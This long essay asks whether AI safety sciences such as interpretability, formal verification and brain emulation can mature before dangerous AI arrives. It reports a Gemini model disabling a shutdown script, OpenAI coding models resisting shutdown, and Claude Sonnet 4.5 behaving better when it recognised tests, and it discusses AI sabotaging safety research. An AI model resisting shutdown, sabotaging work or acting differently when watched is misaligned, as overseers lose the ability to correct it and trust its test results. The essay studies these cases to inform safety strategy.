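The 40 per cent is a realistic figure for laboratory science. Researchers in fields such as biology and chemistry spend about that share of their time on physical work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). For that study, economists analysed 207,000 research sessions. Their model predicts that if AI did everything except the physical work, output would be three to four times as high in those fields and 15 to 16 times as high in fields such as computing and mathematics. Even if every scientist used today's AI, the model predicts only about twice as much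 output in computing and 1.4 times as much in chemistry.

Those estimates can exceed the formula's limits because they describe how much research a fixed budget would buy rather than how soon any one project would finish, and a safety plan needs one particular project to finish.

Scientists report smaller gains so far. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about a quarter. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that for 44 per cent the main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. The survey recruited people through online panels and may have included too many frequent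 AI users, but a growing backlog is what one would expect if AI speeds up thinking but not testing.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academics who use ChatGPT, found that 98 per cent of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But over half of the average scientist's messages were for reading and writing, which don't usually hold up experiments.

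### Proofs and explanations

Formal verification has the most to gain from AI. Writing a proof is almost entirely digital work, and a computer can check each attempt against formal rules, so an AI can fail thousands of times without losing much. Hall contrasts this with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan needed automated theorem proving far beyond what existed then. AI that can solve a Millennium Prize problem has probably supplied much of that capability, since proofs about software tend to be long and tedious more than deep.

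Faster proofs speed up only part of the plan. Suppose proofs are 70 per cent of the work of verifying a power station's control system, and engineers spend the other 30 per cent measuring how the equipment behaves and agreeing on what counts as safe. Instant proofs would make the whole job only 3.3 times faster. When the world model depends on biology, as it does for a machine that makes DNA, laboratory work is again the slow part. AI can draft a safety specification in seconds, but people still have to decide whether it describes what they want.

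Interpretability is just as digital, and its researchers can run an experiment on a network in minutes. AI agents already do some of the work. A person who described one neuron a minute would need about 13 working years to describe the roughly 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B. In the Goodfire study of a related model, agents wrote the descriptions. AI assistants trained to interpret other models could also learn which neurons to switch off to make a given behaviour appear or disappear.

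Interpretability lacks a sure test of whether an explanation is right. AI agents could get much better at describing ordinary behaviour and still miss the rare behaviour that matters. They can also produce plausible explanations much faster than people can check them. If a person would need ten hours to find an explanation and one hour to check it, agents can speed up the work at most tenfold, even if they find explanations instantly.

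Checking AI's output already takes up some of the time that AI saves. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Liao and colleagues found that academics followed up on about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Checking a claim about the hidden goals of a frontier model would need a great deal of expertise.

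### Brains still take time

Schons considers biological data, not computing, the main obstacle to brain emulation. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply through a pipeline with dozens of steps that depend on one another. Even with the help of AGI, the physical work would probably take about as long as this:

| Step after AGI | Time | What sets the pace |
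|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and researchers need at least one batch to find the rules and another to test them |
| Emulate a mouse and check its behaviour | 2–4 months | A scan takes weeks, and correcting a mistake may take another scan |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes weeks, however many machines are available |

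The steps have to follow one another, so together they would take seven to 20 months. The low end assumes that everything works the first time and that someone spends about $10 billion. To do 16,000 microscope-years of imaging in four months, the project would also need 48,000 microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet. A cautious team would want to try the process on monkeys before people, because nobody can scan the same brain twice. AI might replace some of the experiments with simulations of the molecules in a synapse, but with present methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

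If AGI arrives in the next few years, this schedule brings emulation forward by well over a decade. AI would indeed speed up the science, but emulation would still come too late to make the first AGI safe, because the schedule starts only when AGI exists. Emulation could help with later systems if developers stopped at the first AGI and waited.

AI would also speed up some parts of brain implant development more than others. It can improve the software that decodes brain signals, and it may help design better electrodes. But surgeons would still have to operate on animals and then on people, and regulators want to know whether a device is safe after years in the brain. If a two-way implant for healthy people would take 15 years without AI, including five years of trials, it would still take at least five years with AI, however good the design.

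Automated laboratories could relax some of these limits. James Zou of Stanford University, who has built AI systems that run virtual laboratories, told Hall that physical ones can so far automate mostly some chemistry experiments, that animal work is much harder, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. There is little evidence on hands-on work. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 laboratory and field scientists about such work for *Beyond the Desk*, and noted that earlier studies had covered only how scientists use AI at a computer. Automation would make little difference to embryo selection, because nearly all the delay is the wait for children to grow up.

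### AI research is speeding up too

AI can also help people build more powerful AI, and its effect on research is easiest to see there. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent 11 weeks examining internal data about the company's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

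The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong that evidence is.

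Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice as much work from researchers. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on the computing used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the researchers' work has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace today would take 10 times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

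AI research therefore has slow parts of its own. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view, similarly argues that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, faster coding can at most double their output.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the company's speed-up once growth in computing is counted. A company has a strong incentive to buy more computing for experiments when its researchers become more productive. The paper uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If interpretability followed the same rule, ten times the labour with no extra computing would make progress only about 3.5 times faster.

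We can apply these figures to the single-breakthrough example, in which the science takes 20 years on average, dangerous AI takes five, and the deployment lag is two years. Suppose AI progress becomes twice as fast, and safety researchers get the same tenfold help with desk work as AI developers do.

| Illustrative case | Speed-up of the science | Chance it is ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | None | 13% |
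| AI progress doubles, science gets no help | None | 5% |
| AI progress doubles, science is 40% physical | 2.2 times | 10% |
| AI progress doubles, science is digital but short of computing | 3.5 times | 14% |
| AI progress doubles, science is 1% physical | 9.2 times | 24% |

The science that is 40 per cent physical speeds up slightly more than AI does, but its odds still fall from 13 to 10 per cent because the two-year lag has not shrunk. If AI also halved the lag, the odds would be 14 per cent, close to the original 13. Only a science that is almost wholly digital and has enough computing power gains much. Even these results are optimistic, because the table is based on the assumption that safety researchers get as much help from AI as everyone else, and developers can choose to use their AI to build the next model instead.

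The greatest help will probably come last, from systems only slightly less capable than the dangerous ones. Suppose AI that makes desk work ten times faster, without speeding up physical work, arrives six months before dangerous AI. A science in which 1 per cent of the work is physical could make more than four and a half years of progress in those months, but one in which 40 per cent is physical would make only 13 months' worth. The six months could also shrink, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further over the next year.

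### Can AI do the research before anyone has shown it is safe?

The more an AI can contribute to safety research, the more its own safety matters. A misaligned system could sabotage the work, and a system trained to win its judges' approval might produce research that convinces them but is wrong, even without any plan to deceive.

Developers currently rely on testing to judge whether a model is safe to use. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage as very low but not negligible. METR examined the argument for this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning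 threshold. These assessments are reasonable grounds for using today's models. But people want complete interpretability or proof because they expect such assessments to become unreliable as AI grows more capable, and the AI that does the research would have to pass the same kind of assessment.

Proofs ease the problem a great deal. A proof checker of a few hundred lines will reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the author. But the checker doesn't test whether the assumptions in the statement being proved are true. In the lane-change example, an AI that wrote the world model could assume that other drivers never accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared, when some reach 4. The proof would be valid, but the car could still crash. People can catch that error in a one-page specification, but perhaps not in a 10,000-page specification written by the same AI.

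With brain emulation, nothing would check the AI's work. The plan relies on a trusted human mind to oversee AI, but the AI would have built that mind. An AI that worked out how synapses change over months would also be deciding how the emulated person's character develops. An error, accidental or deliberate, might not show until the copy was in charge of something important.

Defenders can answer that a weaker AI can do useful research while it is still too limited to cause a catastrophe, and that each generation can help to check the next. This is probably the best hope of using AI for safety research, but errors can build up. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, and the chances are independent, the chance of missing at least one in ten generations is about 40 per cent. Using models from several developers would help if they failed in different ways, but many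 of them learn from similar data and so may fail in similar ways.

Researchers can also ask for results in a form they can test. If an AI reports that certain neurons carry a hidden goal, researchers can switch those neurons off and see what changes. But a plan based on complete interpretability needs a report that there is no hidden goal, and researchers have no experiment to test that.

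## Can the order of arrival be changed?

Forecasts of when AI and the safety sciences will arrive assume certain funding levels and laws, and people can change both. They can put more money into a safety science, or slow AI down to give the science more time.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He named this strategy differential technological development. He doubted that bans would be enough. If a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. But governments and funders can influence which technologies come first, for example by paying for vaccines and detectors before biological weapons become easy to make.

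The strategy sometimes favours developing AI first. In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. The main exception he saw was that nanotechnology might have to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, since it would make the copying much easier.

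Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if somebody eventually builds everything that is possible and useful. If vaccines had existed before Europeans began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed in the Americas.

People often can't tell which technologies are protective, and this objection is harder to answer. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg expects a technological solution to work best when it acts directly on the problem, when people can agree on whether it has worked, and when researchers only have to improve something that already exists. Formal verification of critical software meets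 these conditions well. Interpretability tools also exist, but researchers disagree about what counts as a correct explanation. Implants and emulation fit badly because they would only produce better or more numerous people, who would still have to make AI safe.

Money can speed up a technology. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each saved a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of the US federal budget. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission energy as its model. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. Customers paid for much of that progress, because even the early panels produced electricity. Nobody would buy a partial emulation, so donors or governments would have to pay for nearly all of the work.

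### What would $100 million buy?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, by the pseudonymous writer djbinder, makes a deliberately simple estimate of what $100 million would achieve if donors spent it on emulation before AGI. The estimate assumes that emulation can reduce the danger only if governments impose a global moratorium on more capable AI once AGI exists. Researchers would then have to use the AGI to finish emulation, which would take about 12 months, before the moratorium collapsed.

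The first step is to work out how much time the money saves. If AGI is ten years away, the whole field might spend $600 million by then and shorten those 12 months by about two. A donor giving $100 million, roughly 15 per cent of the total, would save about nine days. The saving is about the same if AGI is three or five years away. The estimate is small because AGI would soon redo most of the earlier work, and because djbinder thinks nobody can do much in advance about the slowest step, learning how neurons change.

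Nine days matter only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. Suppose it has a chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months, and the money saves *d* months. The chance that the money makes the difference is then about:

*h × d × e^(−hT)*

Here *h* × *d* is roughly the chance of a collapse during the time saved, and e^(−*hT*) is the chance that the moratorium lasts until then. Saving nine days rarely matters if *h* is very small, because the moratorium almost always lasts long enough without them, or if *h* is large, because it almost always collapses too early for them to help. The value peaks at *h* = 1/*T*, when the moratorium lasts, on average, as long as emulation takes. The peak is *d*/(e*T*), or 0.3/(2.718 × 12), which is 0.9 per cent. The two durations are unlikely to match so closely, so djbinder uses 0.3 per cent.

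The remaining inputs are guesses. djbinder gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that governments could sustain a moratorium. Together they make 1 per cent. In that case, emulation in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The result is:

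*1% × 0.3% × 1,000 basis points = 0.03 basis points*

So $100 million would lower the risk by about three in a million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Smaller sums reduce more risk per dollar, because each extra dollar saves less time than the last. djbinder thinks $10 million might be worth spending, at 1.5 basis points per billion, but $1 billion would not be.

Some of these inputs affect the answer much more than others:

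| Illustrative change to one input | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| The moratorium has the length at which speed matters most | 0.9 |
| Emulation lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, not 10 | 0.9 |
| The money saves six months, not nine days | about 6 |
| Both 10 per cent chances are 50 per cent | 7.5 |

The chance that emulation is useful and a moratorium holds affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. If both guesses were 1 per cent instead of 50, the answer would be 0.003. Changing both that chance and the time saved to the more favourable figures in the table would give about 150 basis points per billion, 500 times djbinder's result. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the important disagreements than for deciding whether to fund emulation.

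Defenders of emulation would probably start their case with the nine days. A million measurements of how neurons change might cost about $100 million. If that many were enough and researchers made them before AGI, the spending could save several months. djbinder doubts whether anyone could choose the right measurements without help from very capable AI.

They could also assume a different kind of moratorium. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop AI development before AGI exists, so no AGI would exist to finish emulation in a year. Suppose finishing emulation took 20 years instead, and $100 million (one to five years of the field's present funding) shortened that by two years. The peak value would be 24/(2.718 × 240), or 3.7 per cent, about four times djbinder's peak. But a moratorium would have to last 20 years on average to reach that peak.

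The calculation also leaves out every benefit except lower risk from AI, including the scientific and medical uses that Schons values.

### Spending a lead over China

Slowing AI down gives every safety science more time. Amodei wants to gain that time through export controls on advanced chips. He believes well-enforced controls could keep the United States and other democracies one or two years ahead of China. They could then use part of that lead to make interpretability more reliable before they build the most powerful AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he gave the example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, and conceded that the plan might be futile. He argues that without a lead, neither country would dare to slow down.

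If AGI arrives when Hassabis expects, a reliable diagnostic due in April 2030 has about a 40 per cent chance of coming first. Delaying AGI by six months would raise that chance slightly, to about 46 per cent, and delaying it by two years would raise it to 69 per cent. These estimates use a constant yearly rate, so a delay multiplies every science's chances by the same factor and adds most to those that already have a fair chance. Even with a two-year delay, a human emulation due in 2048 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of coming first.

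The American lead over China may be too short for a pause. In January 2025 Amodei said a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was close to American models seven to ten months older, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. By that estimate, a six-month pause would leave a lead of one to four months. Several competing American companies also share the lead. One that paused alone would lose ground to its American rivals first, so the plan needs either an agreement among them or a law.

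Political support for the controls has weakened. Phenomenal World (October 2025) described the American consensus behind them as breaking down, with the Trump administration now keen to export American chips and models around the world. It also judged that the earlier restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei still listed chip controls among the measures democracies need.

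By mid-2026, Amodei was calling export controls and transparency laws "not enough" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes that independent testers examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such a law might give interpretability more time, because a company that couldn't show its model was safe would have to wait. But if the law covered only public release, the company could still use the model internally to build the next one.

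### Could governments halt AI development?

Proposals for a halt have become more ambitious. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that could last two decades or more.

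No international halt is in force. Amodei accepts that governments may need stricter rules than the ones he proposes, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. But he advises against adopting them yet.

Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban technologies and found that none worked completely. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. A United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in them has stayed low. Bans tend to fail when the technology is easy to copy and many people want it. American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s largely failed because anyone could send the code abroad.

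Training the most powerful AI takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, so inspectors would have something to check during a halt. The other conditions are much less favourable, because demand is enormous and several countries and companies can build the systems. Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that uncertainty and the way material capacities are distributed make it especially hard for states to cooperate over new technologies. Both problems apply to AI, since nobody knows how much a leading country would give up by stopping.

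In the online discussion of the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, its author and a reader disagree about how long a halt could delay AGI. The author thinks a treaty, professional norms and social stigma together could delay it considerably, though not forever. The reader considers that extraordinarily unlikely. He points out that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere. He adds that people tend to accept limits only on the kind of AI they think is close, so researchers working on a different kind can present theirs as the safe alternative.

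A halt on basic AI research would probably be hard to enforce, because the research needs little equipment. A halt on the largest training runs would be easier to enforce and could delay advanced AI by some years, though the delay would shrink as researchers found ways to get the same ability from less computing. A few years might be enough for interpretability or methods of verifying critical software to mature, but not for a generation of genetically enhanced children to grow up.

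### Can a safety science speed up AI?

Sandberg sees an advantage in speeding up protective research because it can go ahead with one willing funder, even if all the others wrongly refuse. But one funder could also start a harmful project by mistake.

The essay on emulation warns that AI developers could use partial results long before anyone had a complete and trustworthy human mind. Researchers have to learn to emulate parts of a brain, including some of what makes people intelligent, before they can emulate a whole one. Emulation research would therefore do harm at every stage before full success, which it would probably not reach. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make matters worse, because it is easier to find a method that works than to find the one a human brain uses. Keeping the results secret is not a promising solution, since the work would take many people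 many years.

Partial results would be useful to AI developers. A neuroscientist at Flourish, which has $500 million in funding, has said the company wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

djbinder estimates that the harm from $100 million of emulation research would be tiny, bringing AGI forward by about a day. The estimate multiplies two figures. Neuroscience contributes perhaps 3 per cent of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Together they make 0.2 per cent of a year, or 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. The 3 per cent is low because neuroscience inspired the first neural networks but has contributed very little to recent advances. djbinder says that Claude wrote most of the appendix containing this estimate, and its inputs are as rough as those for the benefits.

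On djbinder's figures, the same $100 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 0.03 basis points. Losing 0.8 days of preparation for AGI would cancel that benefit if an extra year of preparation lowered the risk by 0.14 percentage points. Anyone who thinks an extra year would lower the risk by more than that, as most people who want to slow AI down presumably do, should conclude from these numbers that the money does more harm than good.

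AI developers have taken little from neuroscience so far, but that would not reassure the essay's author. He argues that this is because neuroscientists have understood so little of how the brain produces intelligence. That could change quickly if an emulation project came close to succeeding. The two views are compatible, because a $100 million project would probably do very little good and very little harm, while a project large enough to emulate a person would be much more likely to teach AI developers something important along the way.

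The reader who doubted a halt accepts this argument about emulation projects but defends mapping the brain's connections. He thinks the danger lies in working out how the cortex learns, and that a large map would add little to what smaller studies have already shown about that. He is more interested in the brain regions behind innate drives such as compassion. These regions contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and at the current pace of about ten a year, characterising them all would take centuries. A full map would show researchers which groups to study first. The essay's author replies that funders have a poor record of judging such trade-offs. He says several past projects promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration and did not deliver that safety.

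Interpretability carries a similar risk, because people who understand why a network works may be able to build a better one. The 2023 Mamba paper tested a new language model architecture on a copying task that came from interpretability research. This shows some influence, but Mamba's designers might have built much the same system without it, and nobody seems to have measured the overall effect. Commercial use could add to the risk. Amodei has said that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries where customers need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require them. The extra revenue could pay for more computing.

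These effects are probably small compared with those of the money and effort that companies already put into making AI more capable, but they differ between projects. Readers can judge a project by asking whether people could build AGI without it. If they could, the research is less likely to speed AI up, but also less likely to happen unless someone funds it for safety reasons. A method for finding hidden goals passes this test fairly well, while a method for finding out why a model fails at mathematics doesn't, because developers would use it to make the next model better at mathematics.

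## What is left of each plan if its science is late?

Four organisations that backed these plans have changed course since 2023, having had to decide what to do without a finished science. The work they kept gives a fair idea of which parts of the plans can survive a delay.

### Four changes of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to build the tools that Guaranteed Safe AI would need. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, led the paper that proposed Guaranteed Safe AI. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing a power grid, under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a system that lets through only the actions it can verify as safe.

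In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA dropped an £18 million part of the programme that would have paid a team to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon appear in commercial models, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA put the money into the tools instead.

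Faster AI saved the programme that expense but made the gatekeeper less realistic. Developers had become less likely to adopt the science, even though it was now more likely to arrive in time. A gatekeeper protects people only if everyone with a dangerous model uses one, and anyone can run an openly available model without it. The programme had assumed that developers might keep high-risk models closed, but *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's overview of the programme, now calls that assumption false. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

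The programme now concentrates on making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once used dedicated wires and now often communicate over the internet. Verified components such as seL4 have withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the work needed to prove software correct has grown steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI will change that before the programme ends in late 2027.

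Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course mainly because it couldn't tell whether its work was helping. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how well they reconstructed a model's activations. Nanda said in December 2025 that he had learned little from the first half of 2024, because a better score didn't show that the autoencoders were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but they did worse than much simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

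Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes what replaced the old goal. Researchers choose a problem that matters for making AGI safe, then find a task on today's models that should show whether they are making progress. They try the simplest method first, even if it isn't interpretability. In one experiment, a Gemini model working through mathematics problems learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers told it that shutdown did, it always complied. Other researchers found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

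AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff, set out in 2016 to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces. It hoped they would make people intelligent and wise enough to solve alignment. As forecasters came to expect AGI sooner, the company moved to working on alignment directly and looked for ways to reuse what it knew about brains. One project studies how the brain produces empathy and altruism, to see whether similar mechanisms would make AI more cooperative. Another would use brain signals to train AI, but only if they improved the training enough to justify the cost of collecting them.

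The company also kept a version of its first plan for later, in which advanced AI would speed up implant research and the implants would then improve human alignment researchers. Like emulation completed with the help of AGI, this work would start only once very capable AI existed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent many years on the mathematical theory of how an intelligent agent reasons and makes decisions. Its plan depended on this theory maturing first, because it hoped that a good enough theory would show how to build such an agent safely. In 2023 it changed its strategy. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans, and it expected policy and communications to take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). According to *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), the institute changed course because it had become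 more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the objective as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development.

AE Studio and MIRI both left their sciences because of forecasts, and they would have left too early if AI progress had then stalled. Instead, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. But a halt to AI development would only give someone more time to find the theory that MIRI was looking for.

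### What partial understanding has delivered

Nanda's main example of useful but incomplete interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests and measured misaligned behaviour at 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so it scored 0 without being perfectly aligned.

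To deal with this, Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations for two prompts, one suggesting that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. Suppose two of the neurons had activations of (5, 2) for the test prompt and (1, 2) for the other. The difference, (4, 0), is a rough guide to how the network represents being in a test. The researchers subtracted a difference of this kind from the model's activations while it took the alignment tests again, and this time they measured misaligned behaviour at about 8 per cent.

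They didn't need to understand the rest of the network to do this. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing partly to find cleaner versions of such directions, did no better than the subtraction.

The 8 per cent does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests were artificial and the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of them. The subtracted direction might also have included a concept that supports good behaviour, in which case removing it would make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. The experiment is strong evidence that the original 0 per cent was misleading, but weaker evidence of the correct figure.

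### Does incremental work abandon the real problem?

In an online discussion, Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's change. He argued that people who choose only projects with a clear path to impact within ten years are unlikely to make the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Most of the AI safety field seemed to Ngo to have given up on the fundamental problem.

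Ngo later made the objection more precise by distinguishing three kinds of safety work. Persuasion work mainly produces evidence to convince politicians and company leaders, engineering work is meant to make models better behaved, and scientific work is meant to discover something fundamental about intelligence. Ngo wanted more scientific work, partly because its success would let people know in advance that a system was safe. He regarded complete interpretability as science, but worried that the pragmatic version would begin as engineering and gradually become persuasion. For example, researchers who stop a model from behaving differently in tests could use the result to fix the model, or merely to make a more convincing presentation to officials.

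Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety group at Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from engineering in this broad sense. He thought that reading models' reasoning, or using safeguards that still work if a model is misaligned, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Ngo answered that this means relying on luck, and that engineering can also do harm. Shah accepted that any part of the field had at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, but he expected the overall effect to be substantially less risk.

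Ngo and Shah both think incremental work might prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether to depend on it without knowing in advance that it will. Ngo's position is strongest if the first serious failure would be irreversible. But nobody can schedule a discovery like Newton's, and many prominent forecasters expect AGI within a few years. Anyone waiting for a fundamental theory therefore also needs a way to delay AI, as MIRI concluded. Shah's approach at least offers something to use in the meantime.

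Ngo's objection is a better argument for keeping some researchers on long-term work than for moving everyone back to it. If a team judges every method by whether it beats a simple alternative within weeks, it will drop some ideas that would have proved useful later. Most researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons before Cammarata returned to them and found them much clearer than expected. Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but believes too many people already prefer to work that way.

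### What each plan leaves behind

| Plan | What the half-finished science yields | What is left if nothing more arrives | Who would carry out the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants and other enhancement | Help for paralysed patients, and perhaps brain recordings for training AI | People supervising AI at ordinary speed, with ordinary software | AI developers, or governments if they halt AI |
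| Whole brain emulation | Brain maps and medical research, but no trusted copy of a person | Living experts with AI tools | AI developers, or governments if they halt AI |
| Complete interpretability | Tools that find some hidden problems and expose misleading tests | Today's tools, with tests of behaviour and monitoring | Developers' own safety teams and outside testers |
| Formal verification | Proofs for particular programs, chips and controllers | Software already verified, with ordinary testing and backup systems for the rest | Engineers who run critical systems, with funders such as ARIA |

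The expected value of a plan depends on how useful its science would be if incomplete, as well as on the odds of finishing in time. Suppose a science has a 10 per cent chance of being complete in time and will otherwise be half finished. If half the science gives half the benefit, the plan is worth 55 per cent of its full value on average (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5). If an incomplete science gives nothing, the plan is worth only 10 per cent. Doubling the chance of finishing would raise the first figure to 60 per cent and the second to 20. Speed therefore matters far more for a plan that needs the complete science.

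Emulation is nearly all or nothing as a safety plan. A mouse emulation could be a great success for neuroscience, but it couldn't check an AI's work. Implants improve gradually for patients, but they won't help enhance researchers until they can improve a healthy person's thinking. Genetic enhancement would produce its first small gains in children, who would be too young to help. Brain recordings are an exception because even crude ones might add a little to the data developers already use.

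If interpretability is late, developers could still use imperfect tools to find some flaws. A tool that finds half of all planted flaws is worth having, and a better one would find more. But neither would let a developer rule out every hidden goal, so a plan that needs that assurance would have to go without it.

Verification brings benefits one component at a time. A finished proof about one program keeps its value even if nobody ever verifies another, though a half-written proof guarantees nothing. This is why ARIA could give up on early agreement about a gatekeeper and still have a programme worth funding. But the benefit may grow more slowly than the number of proofs, because a determined attacker will look for the one way into a water company's network that is still open, even if engineers have secured the other nine.

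The plans in the table also differ in who has to act. Interpretability researchers at AI companies can switch to simpler tests on the same models, with the same colleagues. Companies that make brain implants and laboratories that map mouse brains can't test or monitor somebody else's AI. AE Studio could move because its staff also knew machine learning. If the others run out of time, their fallback depends on AI developers or on governments that never agreed to the original plan.

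MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development whenever governments decide to. Countries could build it without first agreeing that a halt is necessary, and some of it, such as better knowledge of where the largest AI systems are running, would be useful even if they never used the rest. But according to the paper, gaining the understanding needed to restart safely could take decades of research.

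### Are tests of behaviour still reliable?

If these sciences are late, developers will mostly fall back on testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, as they do now.

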